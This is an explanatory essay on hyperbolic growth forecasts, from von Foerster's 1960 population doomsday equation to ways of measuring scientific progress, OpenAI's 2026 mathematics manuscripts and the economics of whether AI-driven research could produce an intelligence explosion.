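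But the trend had ended thirty years earlier. According to IBTimes UK, population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963 and then began to fall. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The formula gives growth of only 1.6% for 1963, rising to 14% by 2020, when the real rate was below 1%. Population grew faster than the formula predicted during the 1960s, and the resulting lead lasted until the 1990s. Anyone who looked only at the totals would therefore have thought the equation was working long after its central assumption, an ever-rising growth rate, had failed.

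### Why the loop broke

The idea behind the equation was more respectable than the date. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave it a firmer basis in "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990". He assumed that every person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology fed more people and did not make them richer for long. In the simplest version, population keeps in step with technology, which gives

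dN/dt = g·N²

where g measures how inventive people are. This is the simple hyperbola again, but now with a reason for the square: one N is the people who have children, and the other is the people who have ideas.

Kremer used a test that did not depend on fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island, and their inhabitants had no contact for thousands of years. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by 1500 they broadly had. The comparison covers only five regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals, but it is better evidence for the loop than a smooth fit to 24 population estimates.

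The loop depends on more food and wealth leading to more people. From the 1960s, that link was too weak worldwide to keep growth accelerating. Demographers call this change the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow some time later. ČT24 lists the usual explanations for the fall in births: family planning, the education of women, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and better child survival, which meant parents needed fewer births to have the family they wanted.

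The transition also explains why the curve fitted so well in the middle of the century. According to El Periódico de Ceuta's *El fin del mundo del 13 de noviembre de 2026* (2026), vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation were cutting mortality quickly while families still had many children. Growth sped up because fewer people died, but this could not continue indefinitely because a death rate cannot fall below zero. Once deaths are rare, population can only grow faster if people have more children, and they were having fewer.

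If Kremer is right about the past, the end of accelerating population growth removed the best-supported cause of accelerating invention, though it did not stop invention. Only a small share of the population does research, so the number of researchers can grow for a long time even if the population does not, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Whether machines could replace the people that accelerating growth would have added is a separate question.

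In October 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in *Science*. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports his view that the modelling was sound but that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. Someone who extended the trends of the Neolithic period from 200 BCE, he writes, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He added a mock doomsday of his own, in which the whole world shrinks by 0.77% a year, as Japan does, and is empty by 5 May 3108. (At exactly that rate nearly two million people would still be alive, so the date must rest on something more.)

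When the day came, most of the coverage was calm. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) compared the 1960 prediction with the Maya calendar scare of 2012, but noted that the prediction was at least based on population statistics. It also quoted the demographer Peter McDonald, who said that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

### Later fits and how far apart they are

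Researchers have continued to fit hyperbolas to history. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds slow exponential growth that gradually accelerated, becoming a true hyperbola only from about 1700. This hyperbolic period is much shorter than the two thousand years von Foerster claimed. Yakovenko connects its start with the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) uses a different method and also dates the start of that revolution to about 1700, but the method has to assume that history required exactly six improbable steps.

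Extended forward, Yakovenko's hyperbola becomes infinite in 2030, only about three years after von Foerster's date. But the data leave the curve in the twenty-first century, and he replaces it with

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

where C is a constant, t₀ is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 the τ hardly matters, and the curve is the old hyperbola. Near 2030 it stops the denominator from reaching zero, so population has a peak where it would have become infinite.

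Bellina and colleagues looked for a common explanation of hyperbolic growth in several fields. They started from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea that new things arise by combining existing ones. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of things, so each new thing speeds up further growth. If only pairs matter, as with parents, population size follows a hyperbola. For great events in the history of life and technology, they assume that combinations of any size can matter, and the hyperbola then appears in the rate at which the events occur.

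They fitted two lists of such events. One has 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet, and comes from work by Modis and Kurzweil. The other, by the physicist Alexander Panov, has 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Here are the dates for all these fits.

| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s | 2026.9 ± 5.5 |
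| Yakovenko | population, from about 1700 | 2030 |
| Bellina and colleagues | population, 1000 to 2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| Bellina and colleagues | world economic output, 700 to 2018 | 2048 ± 0.4 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 27 milestones | 2058 ± 18 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Panov's 20 turning points | 2016 ± 3 |

The margins of error are far too small. For population alone, the dates run from 2026 to 2084, yet the 2084 date is given as accurate to within about seven months. A statistical margin measures how precisely the data fix the date if the equation is right. It leaves out the choice of equation, starting year and method, which matter most here. In earlier work, the hyperbolas for the same two lists of events reached infinity in 2029 and 2027, while the new ones reach it in 2058 and 2016.

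The 2084 date also depends on a curve that no longer fits. The paper makes the curve pass through the actual population of 2020, and the curve then predicts about 120 million more people in the following year. The paper says this agrees with the real increase, but that increase was about 75 million by the paper's own figures. Origo reports that, by coincidence, 2084 is also the year when the United Nations expects population to peak, at 10.3 billion.

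Bellina and his co-authors themselves say that a reliable date is "almost impossible" to obtain. They base this partly on a misreading of the 1960 article, describing Charlemagne and Napoleon as predicting doomsday 300 and 30 years ahead when the article gives those numbers as margins of error. Their own results are much better evidence that a reliable date is hard to obtain.

They also object, more basically, that people and inventions come in whole numbers and that a model that moves forward in steps never becomes infinite at a finite date. Their step-by-step version of the milestone curve puts the next event in 2045 and the one after in about 2065, beyond the supposed singularity, though they call the second date speculative. The objection is correct, but in a yearly version of the population equation, the factor by which population multiplies keeps rising, so the population soon becomes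 impossibly large, though still finite.

The number of American patents, by contrast, grew exponentially after 1900, and the model for them has no date at which the number becomes infinite. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, but they are more closely related to scientific and technical progress than population is.

### What a fitted date can show

Birchenall wants the same caution for forecasts about AI. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports his view that present rates of progress can be real and important without implying an inevitable path of constant acceleration. Anyone who fits a date of infinity to AI measurements has far fewer years of data than von Foerster had. Many of the measurements are also test scores that cannot exceed 100%, so an infinite value would be meaningless. A date fitted to something without a ceiling,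 such as computing power per dollar, would deserve some attention if it stayed roughly the same when the last few years of data were left out, and if the growth rate was still rising. Even then, the forecast could soon prove wrong. The 1960 curve matched two thousand years of estimates to within about 7%, but population growth peaked three years after the article appeared.

A predicted date can be informative even when the predicted event is impossible. If a trend would produce an infinite population in 2026, something must change the trend before then. The date is therefore a deadline for the change, but it gives little indication of when the change will come. The population trend changed in 1963, 63 years before the deadline.

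The curve also does not show what will follow. In 1960 the possibilities included famine, crowding and birth control, and the equation fitted the past equally well whichever lay ahead. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, which is close to what the 1960 paper recommended, but its formula had no term for parents deciding to have fewer children. Growth has now slowed, and the next stage is still in dispute. Yakovenko's curve is symmetrical, so population would peak in 2030 and return to its 2000 level by 2060, while the United Nations expects it to keep growing for another half-century.

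## How scientific achievement could be measured

Scientific progress, unlike world population, has no obvious unit, so anyone who draws its curve must first choose what to count, and that choice affects the curve's shape.

### Publications

In the late 1940s Derek de Solla Price, later a historian of science at Yale, stacked his set of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* by decade against a wall of his home in Singapore and noticed that the height of the piles grew exponentially. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he estimated that there were about ten scientific journals in 1750, a hundred in 1800, a thousand in 1850 and ten thousand in 1900. At that rate, the number doubled about every fifteen years.

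Price's doubling time for science depended on which work he counted. It was about ten years for everything that could pass for science, fifteen under a stricter definition, and nearly twenty for work of very high quality. Over sixty years, a total that doubles every ten years grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every twenty grows eightfold. Eight is the square root of 64, so on Price's figures the best work grows roughly as the square root of all work.

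Price argued that this growth had to level off, forming a logistic curve. Science had already grown 100,000-fold, and he calculated that another hundredfold increase would leave two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He also warned that measures become unreliable near a ceiling, because people change what they count as science, which starts a new curve.

Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz reported in 2015 that the growth in scientific publications had accelerated from under 1% a year before the mid-eighteenth century to 8 or 9% by 2010, which would be faster than exponential. But they counted the references in recent papers, so their counts for the early centuries left out work that is no longer cited. In 2021 they and Robin Haunschild counted publications directly in four databases and found overall growth of 4.1% a year, with faster and slower periods. At that rate the number doubles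 every 17.3 years.

Recent growth has been faster than that average. Mark Hanson and colleagues, in "The strain on scientific publishing" (2024), found 47% more articles in 2022 than in 2016, or about 6.6% a year. The number of working scientists grew much less, if at all, and part of the increase in articles came from publishers putting out more special issues. At 4.1% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 115 years, so it is too early to say that Price was wrong about the ceiling.

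The number of papers is a better measure of activity than of achievement. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet likewise thinks that patents, which Kurzweil uses as evidence of exponential progress, mostly reflect how many people work in a field. Curmedgeon’s Corner, a pseudonymous writer, adds that many papers cannot be reproduced and many patents would not survive a legal challenge.

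### Disruptiveness

Citations offer a way to judge what a paper changed. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used them in "Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" (2023), which covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The idea is that after a disruptive paper, later researchers cite it and stop citing the work it was built on. The score is

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

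where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, four of them also cite its references, and twenty others cite only the references. Then D is (6 − 4)/30, or about 0.07.

Park and his co-authors measured D five years after publication. The average for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, and the average for patents also fell sharply from 1980. Yet the number of highly disruptive works each year stayed about the same. If that is right, their total has grown in a straight line, and the average fell because so many other papers appeared.

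Critics argue that much of the fall comes from gaps in the data. In the example, if the database has lost the paper's reference list, b and c are both zero and D is 10/10, the highest possible score. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) showed that entries with missing references were much more common in the early years, and that most of the fall disappeared when these entries were removed. Park and his co-authors replied that a decline remains without them, so the dispute is now mainly about how large the decline is.

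Longer reference lists cause a separate problem. They give later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's references, which raises b and c and lowers D even if the paper is just as original. Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2024) call this bias "citation inflation". Because of it, the fall in D is weak evidence that science has become less original. The steady number of highly disruptive works is also uncertain, because ordinary papers with missing reference lists can be counted among them.

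### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots great events from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each point's horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic. The points fall roughly along a straight line, with gaps of billions of years at one end and a few years at the other.

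Kurzweil expected to be accused of picking events to suit his argument, so he redrew the chart using fifteen lists, most of them by other people. Modis had already merged thirteen sources, including a list of his own, into a set of "canonical milestones". Culpepper (2015), in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, reports that Modis interpreted this set as a logistic curve that peaked around 1990, after which milestones should come further and further apart. Culpepper thinks 1990 was obviously not the peak and cites IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, although few people would now include Watson in a list of milestones on the scale of the origin of life.

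The chart stopped about thirty years before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to his own day, and the extended line implied that the Singularity was already happening. If the gap between great events is about half the time remaining until the present, they should have come six months apart a year ago and twelve hours apart yesterday.

In The Technium, Kelly concluded from this that the Singularity always falls at "now" on such a chart. He is nearly right, but his reasoning is wrong. He calls the chart exponential and says that any graph with two logarithmic scales shows a singularity at time zero. But events at regular ten-year intervals would make a flat line on such a graph, with no singularity. Kurzweil's line comes from gaps between events that shrink in proportion to the time left before the present. This is hyperbolic growth, with a vertical asymptote at the date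 of the chart.

Better memory of recent events could produce this line without any acceleration. Suppose one important event happened every year throughout history, and a list includes one in ten of the events from around a decade ago, one in a hundred from around a century ago and one in a thousand from around a millennium ago. The listed events would then be about ten, a hundred and a thousand years apart, respectively. On Kurzweil's chart, they would form a straight line that converges on the day the list was written. Using fifteen lists does not remove the bias if they were all written at about the same time.

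This shows only that memory could have produced the line. Life probably did change more slowly in its first billion years than in its last. Kelly thinks people recognise a great transition only after it has happened, so a list may also leave out the most recent important event, which would bias it the other way. Lists from different periods would help to separate real acceleration from the effects of memory and late recognition. If the acceleration is real, the gaps between events on a list made in 1800 should stop shrinking well before 1800, because the point of convergence was still two centuries off. If memory is responsible, the gaps should keep shrinking until about 1800.

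A similar test applies to Kurzweil's own forecast. Gaps that converge on 2045 should look almost the same as gaps that converge on 2005 until the last century or so, and differ most in the last few decades, which his chart left out.

Curmedgeon’s Corner also mentions a count of innovations that appear in more than one history book, which shows a downward trend per person. But a per-person count measures how productive people are. If the number of innovations a year stays the same while the population doubles, the count per person halves even though knowledge still grows.

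### Chollet's straight line

Chollet would plot understanding on the vertical axis. He cites estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years from 1500 to 1900, then grew tenfold in fifty years. He doubts that people understood physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940, and suspects that their understanding grew slightly less in that half-century than in the one before. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but he thought algorithms were only a few times better. He concludes that progress within a field is roughly linear, because early researchers make the easy discoveries and exponentially growing effort only just makes up for the increasing difficulty of later ones.

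*The Singularity is not coming* describes a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher's total impact averaged 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline in impact.

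His scores do not decline exponentially. In an exponential decline each score is the same fraction of the one before, so after a fall from 801 to 310 the third researcher should have scored about 120, not 246. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, very close to the 801, 1,133 and 1,387 expected if the total grew as the square root of effort.

Researchers first take the discoveries with the most impact per point of effort, so at any stage they have taken those above some cutoff, r. The total impact of these discoveries is proportional to 1/r. The total effort they require is proportional to 1/r², because a lower cutoff lets in more discoveries and also ones that take more effort. Impact therefore grows as the square root of effort. This holds for about the first sixteen researchers, and after fifty the field has no discoveries left.

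In this model, when effort grows exponentially, progress does too, at half the percentage rate, until discoveries run short. Price found the same relation between the best work and all work. For progress to be linear, Chollet needs each step to take a fixed multiple of the effort of the last, but his simulation does not produce that. He says he had no data for it and no time to test it.

That leaves his impression of how much people have come to understand. Calling progress linear means claiming that physicists gained as much understanding from 1940 to 1990 as from 1890 to 1940, and that comparison requires a unit of understanding. If you can only say that they understood more at each date than at the one before, you can't tell a straight line from an exponential.

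Chollet later added a note that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplies data for his view. They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which was more important. Physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s to most later ones, while in chemistry and medicine the later ones were rated slightly higher. This is decent evidence that the best discoveries have not become much more important as science has grown. But Nobel committees make at most one award per subject each year, so the survey could not detect a rise in the number of good discoveries.

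### The 722 manuscripts

The mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 is hard to assess with any of these measures. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced an unreleased model's results on open problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families. One family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the manuscripts are not 722 separate discoveries.

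Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, sorted the claims four days after the release. Their percentages give these approximate counts.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts released | 722 |
| Families of results | 372 |
| Problems OpenAI claims to have solved completely | 234 |
| Families with a computer-checked proof | 156 |
| Problems from an AI-made list of the 500 most important | 90 |
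| Results at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics | at least 3 |

Even the shorter counts treat unequal results as equal. One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip, and this manuscript rules them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. A computer has checked the proof, and someone outside OpenAI has checked it again. The result surely matters more than most of the other 371 families, but nobody knows how many of them it should count for.

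The results also depend on one another. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether one method could determine if any given equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and the construction used by two others. OpenAI withdrew all three, leaving 719, and revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair proofs.

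Seventeen of the manuscripts (2.4%) were withdrawn or revised, but this is a minimum because many had not been checked. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each logical step. As Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out, a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. Someone must also confirm that the code states the intended problem, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the collection.

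In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the computer-checked proof, in the language Lean, did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so there may be two proofs, only one of which a computer has checked.

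Human checking has been patchy. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families correspond to a success rate of about 9%.

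OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which is very little for a problem that specialists had left open. This is a possible objection to Chollet, but the average leaves out the failed attempts and the cost of building the model, so it doesn't show how much effort the whole collection took.

The older measures would barely register this. Journals published about 2.8 million articles in 2022, so 722 manuscripts equal a little over two hours' output. Park's measure needs five years of citations, so it could not give a score before 2031. A list of milestones might record the whole collection as one event, if later authors remember it.

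OpenAI's results since then have made the counting harder. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists accepted a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did so by checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The proof adds one to a count of theorems, but on Chollet's measure the gain is small until people can follow the argument.

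Two weeks later OpenAI published a paper on how fast computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one intermediate step appeared to settle another question, open since the early 1970s, about how large a circuit must be to find duplicates in a list. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks this step may matter more than the main result, but in early December no one had independently confirmed it yet. If it holds up, a count of announced results would have missed it, because OpenAI had not announced it.

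A simple count of papers can also be too high. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of the same conjecture on 23 November. The conjecture, from 1979, says that some expressions are easy to define but impossible to calculate efficiently. If both proofs are right, the count rises by two although only one question has been answered.

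### Which shapes survive a change of measure

Whether progress looks exponential can depend on how it is measured. The square root of an exponentially growing quantity also grows exponentially, but more slowly, while the logarithm grows in a straight line. Price and Chollet could therefore agree about every discovery ever made and still disagree about the shape of progress, because they could differ on how much more a great discovery is worth than a small one.

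A vertical asymptote is much harder to remove by changing the measure. In the earlier hyperbolic example, x becomes infinite in year 50. Its square root and logarithm become infinite in the same year, though the logarithm grows far more slowly. If scientific achievement were heading for a vertical asymptote, any measure that tracks it even as loosely as the logarithm tracks x, and has no upper limit, should point to the same date.

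The measures do not point to a common date for the Singularity. Publications grow at an uneven rate that averages about 4% a year over centuries, and the annual number of highly disruptive works seems roughly constant. Only the lists of milestones converge on a date, which is whatever date the list-maker starts counting from. The mathematical results of late 2026 are too recent to have a growth rate. They would begin to look like evidence for a vertical curve if the counts of all results, checked results and major results each grew by a rising percentage over several years.

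## The argument that machines doing research would make progress vertical

The population loop broke because extra wealth stopped producing extra people, and therefore extra inventors. Machines that do research could restart the loop. People can build computers much faster than they can raise and train scientists, and if each advance makes the machines better or cheaper, more research effort goes into the next advance. This argument gives a reason for progress to accelerate, unlike a date extrapolated from a curve, so you can test its premises one at a time.

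### The premises

Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person in all intellectual activities could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the steps more carefully in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He expects people to build a machine as intelligent as they are, unless a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it. Someone could then build a more intelligent machine by improving the method that produced the first. That machine could design a better one, and repeating this step could lead to a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

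The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Suppose intelligence could be measured in units, and each machine could design one 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations the machines would be a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if each gain were half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), they would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first, even though every generation improved on the last.

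Neither argument needs anything to become infinite. Chalmers discusses a separate "speed explosion", in which computers double in speed after every two years of design work. Because the designers run on these computers, they also speed up, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. He accepts that physical limits would prevent this. Recent versions of the argument are also finite. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, which would make the curve very steep but would not give it a vertical asymptote.

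To get from research machines to a vertical curve, you need all of these premises:

1. Progress depends on research effort and on existing knowledge.
2. Machines can supply the effort.
3. Progress makes the machines better or more numerous.
4. Returns to research do not fall fast enough to cancel the gain.
5. No step that machines can't speed up holds back the rest.

Good argued for the loop in the first three and assumed the last two. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that machines could design better machines without an explosion if ideas become harder to find or part of the loop stalls.

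### The equation and its threshold

Economists often describe research with this equation:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

A is the level of knowledge or technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional research effort speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If it is 0.75, doubling them multiplies the rate by only 1.7, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. It is positive if knowledge makes further discoveries easier, and negative if they get harder because the easy ones have already been made.

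With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate rises only if φ is above 1. Now suppose that machines do the research and that their effort rises in proportion to A, so that R = s·A, where s is a constant. Then

dA/dt = c·s^λ·A^(λ+φ)

This is the general growth equation from earlier, with λ + φ in place of 1 + e. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ + φ is above 1, exponential if it equals 1, and slower than exponential if it is below 1.

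Here are two examples, both with λ = 0.75 and with A starting at 1 and growing at 2% a year.

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| First doubling | 32 years | 45 years |
| Each later doubling | 16% shorter than the last | 68% longer than the last |
| A after 100 years | 16 | 3.4 |
| A after 200 years | infinite | 6.3 |

Machines improve machines in both columns, but only one column describes a curve with a vertical asymptote. In the other, growth has slowed to 0.5% a year by year 200.

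The result also depends on how strongly progress increases machine effort. If doubling A made the machines both twice as good and twice as numerous, R would quadruple. Growth in the slow example would then be exactly exponential, because the exponent would be 2 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 1.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, turns a similar equation into a forecast. As an illustration, he measures intelligence by processor speed, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, and assumes people are a hundred times as intelligent as machines. Machines catch up after ten years and take over their own design, and their intelligence becomes infinite about two years later. If people were a thousand times as intelligent, this would happen only five years later. But the forecast assumes that, once machines design themselves, their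 intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its square. If the growth rate depended on the logarithm of intelligence instead, he shows, intelligence would follow a double exponential and stay finite at every date. He also points out that we can't tell from present growth which rule is right, since either can match it with a suitable constant.

History can help with the threshold, though. Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of A as c·R^λ·A^(φ−1). If that rate has been steady for a long time, the increase in effort must have just balanced the increase in difficulty, which gives

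growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ/(1 − φ)

When φ is below 1, this ratio is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. So a technology passes the test if it has grown by a larger percentage each year than the research effort behind it. The two examples have ratios of 1.5 and 0.5.

### How much research machines can do

In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tried to compare machine and human research in dollars. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took the volunteers about 16 hours, worth about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March.

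The best two models achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR's estimates of the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which machines and people give equal value, ranged from nothing to $3,300. Machines were therefore better value only for small amounts of research, whereas the argument for a vertical curve depends on their staying useful as the effort grows. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the strongest models of the autumn were released too late to be tested.

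Figures from real work are more impressive. OpenAI estimates in the November edition of *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

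People still supplied most of the central ideas. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited all its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This small change matters because research that needs people to choose every direction can't move much faster than they can choose.

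The amount of machine effort is also growing quickly. OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per day in October, eleven times as much as in May. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Cunningham and colleagues note, however, that AI companies fund their spending mostly with investors' money rather than revenue. For now, much of the growth in machine effort therefore depends on what investors expect AI to do later.

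### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence about returns to research is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity, meaning growth per unit of research effort, halved about every 13 years.

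A fall in research productivity, which sceptics of the Singularity often cite, shows only that φ is below 1. The loop explodes only if λ + φ exceeds 1. Chips seem to meet this condition easily, since transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, a ratio of five. The whole economy does not meet it, because research effort grew by roughly 4% a year and productivity by much less. So whether the loop explodes or fades could depend on the technology.

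Even the ratio for chips is less encouraging than it looks, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double the research it can do. If research ability rose only as the fifth root of density, the advantage would disappear.

Ed Felten, the computer scientist who doubted that the Singularity is a mathematical singularity, makes a related objection in another post for Princeton CITP. He finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns, as adding computing power does in chess. He says people who predict an explosion need to explain why this is wrong, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

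Chollet's simulation of scientific discovery also falls below the threshold. Its total impact grew as the square root of effort, which corresponds to λ = 1 and φ = −1. If a machine's effort rose in proportion to the impact so far, progress would follow a straight line until the discoveries ran out. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he predicted that a self-improving AI would stagnate unless people gave it exponentially more computing power, and that with this extra power its progress might be linear.

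### The slowest step

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out an economic version of the argument in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017). They describe production and research as sets of tasks that machines gradually take over. If machines do every research task, new ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Under some assumptions output becomes infinite at a finite date, and under others it stays finite at every date while its growth rate rises forever.

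They also give the main objection. If tasks can't replace one another, progress depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Suppose a project needs five days of calculation and five days of laboratory work. Machines that calculate a hundred times faster would cut the total from ten days to 5.05. Even infinitely fast machines would cut it only to five, so faster calculation can at most double the project's speed.

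In a 2015 working paper, "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", William Nordhaus looked for signs of this loop in the US economy. His model depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour and ordinary machinery. If it can replace them easily, growth should speed up as computing gets cheaper, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital. His tests suggested that the singularity was not near. Kendiukhov points out that Nordhaus didn't distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a particular date from growth that merely accelerates. Nordhaus's data also predate today's language models, and hyperbolic growth looks unremarkable in its early years, so the tests are better evidence about the past than about the future.

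In AI research itself, the bottleneck may be computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% to train finished models. Adding a million automated researchers would produce more ideas without adding chips to test them on. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. One version of their estimate implies that they can, but another implies that they can't, because it assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

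A better method may also pay off only in a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme equation:

C = T × (the smaller of A and T)

C is the capability of the AI, T is the computing power used to train it, and A is the quality of the methods. Once A is larger than T, better methods add nothing until someone builds more computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that methods had improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, so computing power could limit progress in this way. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. If chips became scarce, they could look for other kinds of methods.

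Cunningham and colleagues expect machines to help with some parts of the work more than others, and think the result may be a "growth spurt". Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed on that chip. AI could make such improvements very quickly and then have none left. The need to build data centres can also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

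### How strong the feedback is

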